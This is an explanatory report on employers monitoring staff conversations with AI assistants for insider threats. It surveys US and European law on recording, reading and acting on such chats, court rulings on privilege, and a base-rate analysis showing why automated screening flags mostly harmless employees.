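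An AI provider often doesn't know where its users work. A personal account may show only a private email address, and a relative's account may show nothing about the employee. To alert employers, the provider would have to match accounts with staff lists and then watch those people's private conversations for their employers' benefit. Providers have an ethical reason to refuse to do this, and also a commercial one, because many people would stop using such a service for anything private.

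A provider with full access to conversations can still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI had the complete text of the first account in the Tumbler Ridge case. Its software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but nobody told the police in time. An employer would also struggle to decide what a worrying conversation means, usually with much less of the text.

### Protection that does not require reading private conversations

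**Limits on data leaving work systems** are probably the most useful alternative, because they work whichever AI tool an employee uses. An employer can restrict who opens a file and block uploads, printing and removable drives for sensitive material. These limits stop careless uploads and some deliberate thefts. They can't stop someone from remembering information, as Yaroch allegedly did with the recovery phrases, or from photographing a screen. According to Netskope, which sells tools to enforce data protection policies, half of organizations have no enforceable policies of this kind for AI apps.

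Providing good AI tools at work mainly helps with careless employees. If the office assistant is as capable and convenient as the public one, staff have less reason to paste a contract into a personal account, and the employer keeps control of the text. Netskope's figures fit this, since personal use fell as managed accounts spread. The Gartner survey suggests that many people keep using a personal tool anyway. Clear permission to use AI would also help employees who hide their use because they fear looking lazy. Approved tools do little against a deliberate thief, who may keep incriminating questions off them.

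Device rules suit small areas with very sensitive information. Banning phones from a secure room prevents people from photographing documents or dictating them to a chatbot while inside. This might have prevented some of the conduct in the OpenAI bugging case, in which prosecutors say the engineer photographed confidential files. The rule is easy to understand and applies to everyone equally, but it would be impractical for a whole office and has no effect after people go home.

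Colleagues can notice changes that no log contains, whatever device a person uses. The U.S. Army's *Army, CECOM emphasize vigilance during National Insider Threat Awareness Month* lists financial distress, resentment toward supervisors, irregular hours and unusual interest in sensitive information among the signs to look for. Its advice is to report a pattern over time and not to treat a single behavior as cause for alarm. Colleagues may also unfairly report someone they dislike or someone whose background makes them suspicious. Staff will hesitate to report a friend who is in debt unless they believe the report can lead to help.

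## What the law allows an employer to record and read

An employer able to record an employee's AI conversation may have no legal right to do so. A right to record it doesn't always include a right to read it, or to punish someone for what it contains. US law mostly permits recording and reading if the employer gives notice, and protects employees mainly by limiting what the employer may do afterward. European law requires the employer to justify the monitoring from the start. SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024), written for US financial firms, calls American law "generally permissive" and warns that EU law may prohibit some of the precautions it recommends.

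Courts developed most of the relevant rules in cases about telephones, email and pagers. As of December 2026, no major ruling appears to address an insider-threat program that reads employees' conversations with an AI assistant, so lawyers have to argue from the older cases.

### Recording in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication. Offenders face up to five years in prison, fines of up to $250,000 ($500,000 for an organization) and civil damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Employers usually rely on the exception for consent or the one for providers of communication services.

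The consent exception applies when one party to the communication agreed to the interception beforehand. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private employer loses this protection if it intercepts the message in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Officials acting under government authority have a similar exception without that condition.

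Consent normally comes from a signed policy or a login notice, and vague warnings may not be enough. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), store owners who suspected an employee of involvement in a burglary secretly recorded her phone calls. They had told her that they might monitor calls, but a federal appeals court decided that this did not prove her consent. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), another appeals court held that an employee's consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not cover a personal call about a job interview. A policy that mentions only "internet use" probably covers a chatbot in a browser, but one that names AI conversations, attachments and deleted chats would leave much less room for dispute.

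If the employee never consented, the employer might argue that the AI company is a party to the conversation and agreed to the recording in its contract. This argument is largely untested. The U.S. Code defines a "user" of a communication service as a person or entity, which fits the company that provides an assistant better than the model.

The provider exception lets a communication service intercept messages when this is necessary to run the service or to protect its rights or property. An employer that runs a model on its own servers has a reasonable claim to be the provider. One that buys ChatGPT Enterprise has a weaker claim, since OpenAI runs the service. Even an employer that qualifies as the provider could more easily defend scanning for stolen designs, which are its property, than scanning for signs of loneliness.

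In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California held that a device recording keystrokes did not intercept an electronic communication under the Wiretap Act, because the signal between the keyboard and the computer stayed inside the machine. Other courts have questioned this reading. If it is right, the Act does not protect a complaint that an employee types to an AI assistant and deletes before sending.

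### Logs that the AI company hands over

A different law, the Stored Communications Act, governs most enterprise logs because employers retrieve them from storage. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, exempts access that the service provider has authorized. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exemption to a company that searched email stored on its own system.

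An outside provider needs permission to disclose what it stores, and whose permission it needs depends on the kind of service. A "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for customers, may disclose content with the consent of the subscriber, such as an employer that pays for the accounts. An "electronic communication service", which carries messages, needs the consent of a sender or recipient. *Public Employees' Right to Privacy in Their Electronic Communications* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) describes a case in which a pager company gave a California city transcripts of a police officer's messages. The city was the subscriber, but an appeals court classed the company as an electronic communication service and ruled that the disclosure was illegal.

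An AI assistant resembles a remote computing service more than a pager service does, because it processes the customer's text. But the statute's description applies only if the provider is not allowed to use the content for anything beyond storage and processing. Enterprise contracts that prohibit training on customers' data fit that description better than consumer terms that allow it. The AI company could also argue that it is the intended recipient of every prompt and can therefore give its own consent to disclosure. An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting each employee's written consent.

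### State notice and privacy laws

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring:

| State | What the employer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York (private employers) | Give written notice on hiring, get an acknowledgment and post the notice | $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut | Give prior written notice and post it, except in some investigations of suspected misconduct | $500, $1,000 and $3,000, on the same scale |
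| Delaware | Show a notice on each day of use, or get a one-time acknowledgment | $100 per violation |

None of these laws mentions AI assistants, but New York's covers "internet access or usage", which should include chatbot use. The New York law exempts systems that manage the volume of traffic, don't target particular people and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. An employer that links conversations to named employees would have trouble claiming that exemption. Once an employer has given notice, these statutes place almost no limit on what it records, and the penalties are small for a large company.

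California sets stricter limits. Its wiretap law generally requires every party's consent, and since January 1, 2023, its consumer privacy act has applied fully to employees of larger businesses. Those employees can ask what personal information their employer holds about them, and the employer may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. Under regulations in force since January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated tools to infer an employee's health, reliability or behavior from systematic observation. It has until the end of 2027 to assess systems it was already using. Software that scores AI conversations for signs of distress would almost certainly need such an assessment.

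### Reading a conversation after recording it

Few US rules stop a private employer from reading what it has lawfully recorded. An employee can sue for invasion of privacy, but usually must show an intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), an employer promised staff that their email was confidential, then fired a man over his messages, and a federal court rejected his privacy claim. A clear monitoring notice further weakens an employee's case.

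Government employees have stronger protection because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the state. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a public hospital searched a doctor's office. The Supreme Court agreed that the doctor could reasonably expect privacy there, but the justices split over how to judge the search. Lower courts have mostly followed an opinion joined by four justices. Under that opinion, a work-related search does not require a warrant, but the employer must have a good reason to begin and must keep the search within what that reason justifies.

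*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) tested these ideas on pager messages. The police department had a policy telling officers to expect no privacy, but a lieutenant told them he would not audit their messages if they paid for exceeding the monthly limit of 25,000 characters. The chief later obtained transcripts to check whether the limit was too low, and found highly personal messages between Sergeant Jeff Quon and his wife or girlfriend.

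In *City of Ontario v. Quon*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the search. Kennedy (2010) wrote for the Court that settled principles could resolve the case, although it touched "issues of far-reaching significance". The justices assumed, without deciding, that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy. They rejected the appeals court's view that the search was excessive because the city could have used less intrusive methods, such as asking Quon to remove the personal messages himself.

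The city reviewed two months of messages to answer a limited question. Opening one agency employee's AI log after a suspicious download resembles that search fairly closely. Reading everyone's conversations to find out who is unhappy does not, because no particular event justifies the search and it has no obvious stopping point. *Supreme Court Holds Steady on Workplace Privacy*, from the digital rights group CDT, advised employers that a "no privacy" policy has to be clear and consistently applied. A manager who tells staff that the office AI assistant is a safe place for personal questions may undo a carefully written policy, as the lieutenant nearly did.

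The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to private contractors. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railroads because federal regulations required or strongly encouraged the tests. A contractor's employee could make the same argument about insider-threat monitoring on classified systems, which federal rules require. The argument is weaker for an AI office assistant on an unclassified network, where the monitoring is largely the contractor's choice.

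### Login banners

A military case shows why the wording of a notice matters. A service member had emailed others about how to beat a drug test. According to Defense Industry Daily, the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ruled that she had not received adequate notice that users of government computers had no right of privacy, and set aside the findings against her. The Defense Department then replaced its notice banner.

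The Department of Defense's standard user agreement text (2008) tells users that their communications "are not private" and that the government routinely intercepts them, including for misconduct and counterintelligence investigations. The agreement treats recording a message and using it against someone as separate matters. Users do not consent to the investigative use of privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists or clergy, but the government may still capture those messages for any authorized purpose and use them to defend the network.

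The banner covers Defense Department systems. A contractor's network has the contractor's terms, which may not include the banner's exception. Even on Defense Department systems, the exception probably doesn't cover an employee who asks a chatbot for psychiatric advice, because a chatbot is not a psychotherapist or a psychotherapist's assistant.

### Federal records of political and religious speech

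The Privacy Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include free speech, worship and petitioning the government. It allows such records if a statute or the person concerned expressly authorizes them, or if they fall within an authorized law enforcement activity. When an agency employee uses an AI assistant to draft a letter to Congress or a prayer for a vigil, the conversation shows how the employee exercises these rights.

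Courts have not yet tested whether screening the whole staff's AI logs counts as a law enforcement activity. They also disagree about when an agency may keep old records. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a California-based appeals court required a current law enforcement reason for keeping each record. The appeals court in Washington, DC, had earlier allowed an agency to keep a record that was relevant when the agency collected it. An agency that follows the stricter rule would have to delete flagged political remarks once it had cleared the employee. The Privacy Act generally doesn't cover a private company's own files, including a contractor's archive, unless the contractor keeps the records on an agency's behalf.

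### Using a conversation against an employee

US private-sector employers can fire most workers for almost any reason the law does not specifically prohibit. A bank could fire a trader for asking an AI assistant to help write an insulting email about a client. The main legal protections depend on the subject of the conversation.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employee who asks an AI assistant to draft a joint letter about unpaid overtime is preparing for group action, which the act can protect even before anyone else has joined. If the employee complains to the assistant without meaning to involve colleagues, the protection probably doesn't apply. Employers may not spy on organizing efforts, so flagging conversations that contain the word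 "union" would be risky. In a 2022 memo, the labor board's general counsel proposed a broader presumption against intrusive monitoring, but the acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025.

Whistleblower laws protect reports to particular recipients. A defense contractor may not punish an employee for telling an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain company officials about serious waste or lawbreaking on a contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission prohibits anyone from impeding communication with it about possible securities violations. A draft that an employee writes with an AI assistant may not yet be a report, so it is untested how far these laws protect the employee if the employer finds the draft and acts before the employee sends it.

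Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may ask employees about a disability only when the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Reading a health remark by chance might not count as asking, and some courts have held that the act's confidentiality rule does not cover information an employee volunteers. Using software to search for the names of psychiatric drugs looks much more like asking. Courts have not settled whether monitoring conversations counts. But once an employer knows of a disability, it may not dismiss a qualified employee because of it.

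Monitoring can affect cleared employees' security clearances as well as their jobs. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) reminds contractors and their cleared employees to report any adverse information that could affect someone's eligibility for classified access. The government's clearance guidelines prohibit a negative inference based solely on mental health counseling, but officials have not said publicly whether that protection covers someone who seeks similar help from a chatbot. If it does not, a person who uses an AI system because no therapist is available could have less protection than one who sees a therapist, which would be hard to defend as security policy.

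### Demanding access to a private account

Security Executive Agent Directive 5, *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), allows agencies to collect public social media posts in clearance investigations. Agencies may not ask people to give up passwords, log into a private account or otherwise reveal non-public content. They also may not enlist a third party to get around privacy settings.

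Whether the directive covers chatbots depends on its definition of social media as tools for "the creation and exchange of user generated content". A companion app on which users publish characters and share chats fits this quite well. A private session with an assistant fits less well, since nobody else receives what the user writes. If the assistant is not social media, the directive does not stop an investigator from asking for the log. If it is, an investigator may be able to collect a conversation that the user has published through an open link.

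The directive also applies only to background investigations and clearance decisions, and it leaves agencies free to conduct other lawful inquiries. ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016) notes that it does not require investigators to consider social media. For people who already hold clearances, however, a separate statute requires agencies to include social media among the sources for reviews that take place at least twice every five years, according to Jones in *Social Media on the SF-86*.

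More than two dozen states restrict employers' demands for access to personal accounts. California's definition of social media includes "online services or accounts", so it probably covers chatbots. Employers there may still ask for content they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. New York's law, in force since March 2024, protects accounts an employee uses "exclusively for personal purposes". Many employees also use their personal chatbot accounts for work, and they may lose that protection without knowing it.

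A saved password does not give an employer permission to open an employee's personal account. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a fitness company opened a former employee's private email with login details he had left on a work computer. A federal court in New York found that this violated the Stored Communications Act. By the same reasoning, an employer that finds a work laptop still signed in to a personal chatbot account should not browse the account's history. The employer has much stronger legal ground for recording what an employee types on that laptop after clear notice.

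### Whether a chat with an AI is legally privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice from disclosure to courts and opponents. The work product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In February 2026, federal courts reached different results on whether AI conversations were protected, partly because the cases involved different protections.

In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors accused the executive Bradley Heppner of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target, he used the public version of Claude, without being told to by his lawyers, to write reports on his possible defense. FBI agents seized about 31 documents containing the exchanges, and he claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected them.

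In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected claims that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected Heppner's conversations with Claude. He found that Claude is not an attorney and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was perhaps a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so what mattered was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims providing any. Sending the results to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. The documents were not work product because no lawyer had directed Heppner to prepare them and they did not reveal his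 lawyers' strategy. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot could act as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer directed its use.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a plaintiff in Detroit represented herself and used AI to prepare her case. The court protected her work product because AI platforms are "tools, not persons" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*), so using one had not disclosed her material to an opponent. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. The court in *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case, also favored protection; *AI, privilege, and discovery in view of 'Heppner' and 'Morgan'* (Desai and Haars, 2026) compares the case with *Heppner*. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper Globes that a Texas court found a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute privileged.

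Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) points out that courts did not rule that lawyers lost privilege by searching Westlaw or Lexis, even though outside companies processed the searches. This is a good comparison for critics of *Heppner*, but Heppner was not a lawyer doing research, and the comparison does not answer Rakoff's point that privilege requires a relationship with an attorney.

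Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for workplace AI assistants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says Rakoff left open the question of non-public AI tools, and the law firm Mintz (2026) advises companies to use enterprise platforms with confidentiality terms for sensitive matters. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Confidentiality terms address only part of Rakoff's objection, since an enterprise assistant is still not a lawyer.

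Those terms mainly protect the company against outsiders. An employee who asks the office AI assistant whether to sue the company has a weak claim of confidentiality against the employer, because the company may monitor that system. If the employee is gathering facts for the company's lawyers, any privilege normally belongs to the company, and insider-threat staff should consult those lawyers before passing the text to a government agency. Under *Heppner*, a chatbot conversation about a clearance dispute would probably also fall outside the exception in the Defense Department banner, unless the person's lawyer had directed it.

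### The European tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for recording, storing, reading or scoring employees' AI conversations. Consent is rarely valid because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most private employers rely instead on "legitimate interests". They must identify a real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the employees' rights.

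The regulation requires an additional justification for processing sensitive data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, union membership and sex life. An employer can process such data where employment law requires it or where it needs the data for a legal claim, but there is no general exception for corporate security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Meta, that collecting mixed data in bulk counts as processing sensitive data if even one item is sensitive and the items can't be separated at the time. An archive of candid AI conversations will almost certainly contain such items. How regulators would apply the ruling to an archive that nobody opens is untested, but the ruling is a serious obstacle to keeping all conversations in case they are needed later.

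Before starting high-risk monitoring, an employer must also complete a data protection impact assessment, which describes the system, assesses whether it is necessary and sets out safeguards. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a real-estate company €40,000, partly because its software took regular screenshots of employees' computers and the company had not done an assessment. Screen capture is a standard part of user activity monitoring in the United States.

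Human rights law adds its own tests. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked a sales engineer to open a messaging account for customers and had banned personal use. It recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It directed national courts to consider:

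- whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring beforehand;
- how much it collected, for how long, and how many people saw it;
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content than for recording traffic;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- whether safeguards kept the employer from reading content without prior notice.

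The Court added that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It differs most clearly from *Quon* in asking whether the employer could have used less intrusive methods. A European employer that could block uploads of restricted files therefore has to explain why it also needs to read everyone's prompts.

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council also needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology capable of monitoring behavior or performance. This includes an enterprise assistant with searchable logs. A Hamburg labor court decided in January 2024 that a council's agreement was not required for staff to use ChatGPT through personal accounts, because the employer could not see the data. Agreements between employers and works councils must still meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements,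 including necessity, as the Court of Justice held in December 2024.

UK law still follows the GDPR closely. In its 2023 guidance, the UK data protection regulator tells employers to give clear notice, use the least intrusive workable method and carry out an impact assessment for high-risk monitoring. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognizes crime prevention and national security as legitimate interests that don't require a balancing test. The employer must still show that the monitoring is necessary, and the special rules for health data still apply.

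### The EU AI Act and emotion in text

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk. Employers that use them will have to assign trained people to oversee them, keep the systems' logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which would not cover a car manufacturer that scans its engineers' conversations for trade secrets.

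A ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2, 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. At first sight, the ban seems to cover software that reads an AI conversation and labels the employee angry or desperate.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace may not cover analysis of employees' typed conversations with AI, because the act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. The article containing the ban refers only to systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometrics, so a lawyer could argue that the ban also covers text. But the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the biometric definition to the ban and treat sentiment analysis of text as outside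 it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

The guidelines do apply the ban to emotions inferred from how someone types. A program that infers stress from the words "I can't take this anymore" may be lawful under the ban, but one that infers it from the typing rhythm is not. Spoken conversations with an assistant raise the same problem if software analyzes tone of voice. The distinction does little to protect employees, because what they write can reveal far more about their mood than how fast they type. Even where the ban does not apply, a label such as "depressed" may be health data under the GDPR.

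### One health question, three employees

Suppose three employees each ask their employer's AI assistant, "I've just started lithium. Is it safe to work night shifts?" Lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder, so the question suggests a diagnosis without naming it. The first employee has a security clearance and works for a private US defense contractor, where she uses the assistant on the unclassified network. The second works for a bank in New York, and the third is an engineer at a private German company with a works council.

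| | US defense contractor | New York bank employee | German engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the employer record it? | Yes, with clear notice or consent | Yes, with the written notice that state law requires | Only with a legal basis, a justification for health data and the works council's agreement |
| May a person read it? | Usually yes | Usually yes | Only for a specific reason that outweighs the engineer's privacy |
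| May the employer act on it? | Not because of the diagnosis alone; a real safety or security concern may justify follow-up | Not because of the diagnosis alone | Very unlikely |
| What is untested? | Whether protection for counseling covers advice from AI | Whether searching for drug names is a medical inquiry | Whether the company may store such text in a sealed archive |

The contractor's analyst has the hardest decision. Cleared staff must report a colleague's apparent mental health problem if they have reason to believe it may affect the person's ability to protect classified information. A single question about taking medicine safely does not give them that reason, and may well show good judgment. If the analyst reports it anyway, the government may open a review in which the employee will have to explain a private medical question.

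The bank needs no security mandate to record the question, and its employee has fewer procedural protections than the German engineer. The bank could, for example, lawfully discover the question while investigating leaked client data. If it then moved the employee off a desk because a manager associated bipolar disorder with bad decisions, state and federal disability law would help the employee, though New York's notice law would not.

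The German engineer's company would have trouble legally collecting the question through a system that scans everyone. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court ruled on a web developer whose employer had recorded his keystrokes and taken screenshots. The employer had told staff that it would log their internet use, but it had no concrete suspicion that he had committed a crime or serious breach. The court refused to consider the evidence and held the dismissal invalid. German courts sometimes admit improperly collected evidence. In 2023 the same court allowed footage from a visible camera that allegedly showed deliberate misconduct, even if the recording broke data protection rules. That exception would not help the engineer's company, because a question about lithium shows no misconduct.

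## Screening millions of harmless conversations

Even when an employer may lawfully read its staff's AI conversations, a large workforce produces far too many for people to read them all, so software has to select which ones they read. Because insider threats are rare, most of the conversations it flags will be harmless, even if the software is accurate.

The screening software's false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that point to a real case. Software with a very low false-positive rate can still have very low precision.

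### One employer, one year

Suppose an employer's software scans every conversation on its enterprise assistant. All of these inputs are assumptions:

- The employer has 50,000 staff, who each have 10 conversations on each of 220 working days.
- The software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.
- An analyst needs ten minutes to review a flag.
- Five employees are deliberate insiders. Over the year they leave 20 telling conversations between them, meaning ones that would give an analyst good reason to look further.
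- The software flags 80% of the telling conversations.

The staff have 110 million conversations a year (50,000 × 10 × 220), and the software flags about 110,000 harmless ones. Reviewing those takes about 18,300 hours a year. An analyst who works eight hours a day for 220 days works 1,760 hours a year, so the employer needs about ten full-time analysts.

The software also flags 16 of the 20 telling conversations, so about one flag in 6,900 is real. Each analyst would review more than 10,000 flags a year and see one or two real ones. An analyst who has dismissed thousands of flags in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

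The example counts only conversations on the employer's own assistant. Any that the insiders have on a private phone would add to the misses.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | False flags a year | Full-time analysts | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110,000 | 10 | 1 in 6,900 |
| The software flags every telling conversation | 110,000 | 10 | 1 in 5,500 |
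| Ten times as many insiders and telling conversations | 110,000 | 10 | 1 in 690 |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 11,000 | 1 | 1 in 690 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 1.1 million | 104 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 100 conversations per employee a year | 5,000 | Half of one | 1 in 310 |

Finding more of the insiders' conversations barely improves precision, because harmless flags far outnumber real ones. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. For half of the flags to be real, the software could wrongly flag only 16 of 110 million conversations.

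The last row matters because ten conversations a day may be too many for a typical employee. The best public check is usage data from the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May 2026, roughly half a year after the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user. A conversation usually contains several prompts, but even if each prompt were a separate conversation, the average user would have fewer than 100 conversations a year.

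That average includes people who had only just joined or who tried the platform once, and use has grown since. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, counted more than 1.6 million users in the first six months. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure for a single week by September, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) describes a large group of heavy users. An employer should therefore put its own usage figures into the example, because false flags will increase as staff use AI more, even if the number of insiders doesn't.

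### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The low precision follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of the workforce who are insiders. With five insiders among 50,000 employees, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears among insiders divided by how often it appears among everyone else.

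For example, suppose insiders are 20 times as likely as other employees to ask an assistant how to move abroad with a large sum of money. When an employee asks this, the chance that the person is an insider rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. The question is a useful indicator, but about 499 of every 500 employees who ask it are harmless.

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, evidence must be about 10,000 times more likely to come from an insider than from anyone else to indicate a 50% chance of an insider. Hardly any prompts are that distinctive. Even the recorder prompts in the OpenAI bugging case stood out mainly in hindsight.

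Separate pieces of evidence can reach this level together, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces multiply. Two independent pieces with a ratio of 100 each are as strong as one with a ratio of 10,000. Questions about file-copy alerts and USB drives are not independent if an employee asks both because she manages the company's laptops.

The same rule explains the flags in the example. The software flags 80% of telling conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 800. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a conversation is telling by 800, but this raises them only from one in 5.5 million to about one in 6,900.

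The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and a program would struggle to replace it with a measured figure. A count of convicted spies leaves out uncaught spies and employees who stole designs or damaged equipment. Screening works better if the true rate is higher. If 1 employee in 1,000 were an insider, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000 to reach even odds.

### Counting people instead of conversations

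An insider-threat program investigates people, so it also needs an estimate of how many employees the software will flag. Each employee in the example has 2,200 conversations a year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the software will falsely flag a harmless employee about twice a year on average. The chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 89%.

Analysts would therefore read something written by about 44,500 harmless employees. All five insiders would probably have a flag too, but because nearly everyone would have one, a flag would raise the chance that a person is an insider only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,900.

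This calculation treats false flags as random. In practice they would probably fall mostly on certain people, such as security engineers, personnel staff, and employees with family abroad. If all the false flags came from 5% of the workforce, those 2,500 people would have about 44 each a year. A harmless security engineer could then be flagged nearly every week for doing normal work.

A program could use the number of flags per employee as evidence. If flags are random and each insider has four telling conversations, investigating only people with six or more flags would select about 1,250 harmless employees and, on average, two of the five insiders. About one in 560 of those selected would be an insider, compared with one in 8,900 before, but the program would miss more than half of the insiders.

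A different kind of system could judge a whole year of each person's conversations together. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless people and caught four of the five insiders, analysts would have 54 people to investigate, including the four insiders. A small team could investigate that many carefully.

Buyers of screening software should therefore ask whether a vendor's false-positive rate applies to conversations or to people. In this example, a rate of 0.1% means 110,000 false flags a year if it applies to conversations but only 50 if it applies to people. A system that achieved that rate for people would be far harder to build. It would also have to analyze everything an employee wrote in a year, which is as intrusive as reading Maya's six weeks of conversations from beginning to end.

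### How common distress is among ordinary users

Software can interpret an employee's messages correctly and still produce a false positive for an insider-threat program. For example, even if it detected distress perfectly, nearly all the employees it flagged would be harmless to their employer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of serious distress and emotional reliance appear in ChatGPT. The last column applies the weekly rates to the example, assuming all 50,000 employees use the assistant in a given week and resemble ChatGPT's users.

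| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages | Employees a week in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 75 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 75 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

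Even these small percentages represent many more people than there are insiders. The workforce in the example has five insiders, while 75 people show signs of emotional attachment in a single week. If an insider were ten times as likely as other employees to show such signs, only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged for attachment would be an insider. The factor of ten is a guess, and insiders may be no more likely than anyone else to become attached to a chatbot.

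Even if each of the year's 110 million conversations contained only one message, OpenAI's rate would give 33,000 messages showing emotional attachment. Employees probably confide less in an office assistant than people do in ChatGPT at home, so the true number could be much lower. But it would have to be lower by a factor of more than 1,000 to come close to the 20 telling conversations.

The numbers also depend heavily on definitions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because small differences in how it measures rare conversations greatly affect the result. In the Anthropic-led study of Claude conversations, about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. At that rate, the example would produce more than 360,000 such conversations a year.

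OpenAI accepts some false positives when detecting unsafe conversations because it would otherwise miss too many of them. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A false positive does little damage if the assistant responds by mentioning a crisis line, but in an insider-threat program it can put a private conversation in front of an investigator.

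### Tests of language models on insider-threat data

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is ambitious compared with what language models have achieved in published tests. Three studies tested models on simulated workplace records, not real employees' conversations with AI, so they give only a rough idea of how such screening would perform.

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, simulated a company for 51 days. A conventional program decided what every employee did, and language models wrote only the wording of messages and documents, so Flynt knew exactly who was guilty. There were three insiders:

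- a careless developer who put passwords and access keys in code;
- a disgruntled employee whose messages turned sour and who looked at other departments' work;
- a thief who copied files but kept his messages deliberately neutral.

Ten models first examined records from before any of the insiders had done anything wrong. Seven each flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, or 2.1%. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81.3%. In a workforce of 50,000, even the lower rate would put about 1,040 innocent people under suspicion. But 48 people are too few to measure a low rate precisely. To show with reasonable confidence that a system flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent staff, a test would need about 3,000 innocent employees and no false flags.

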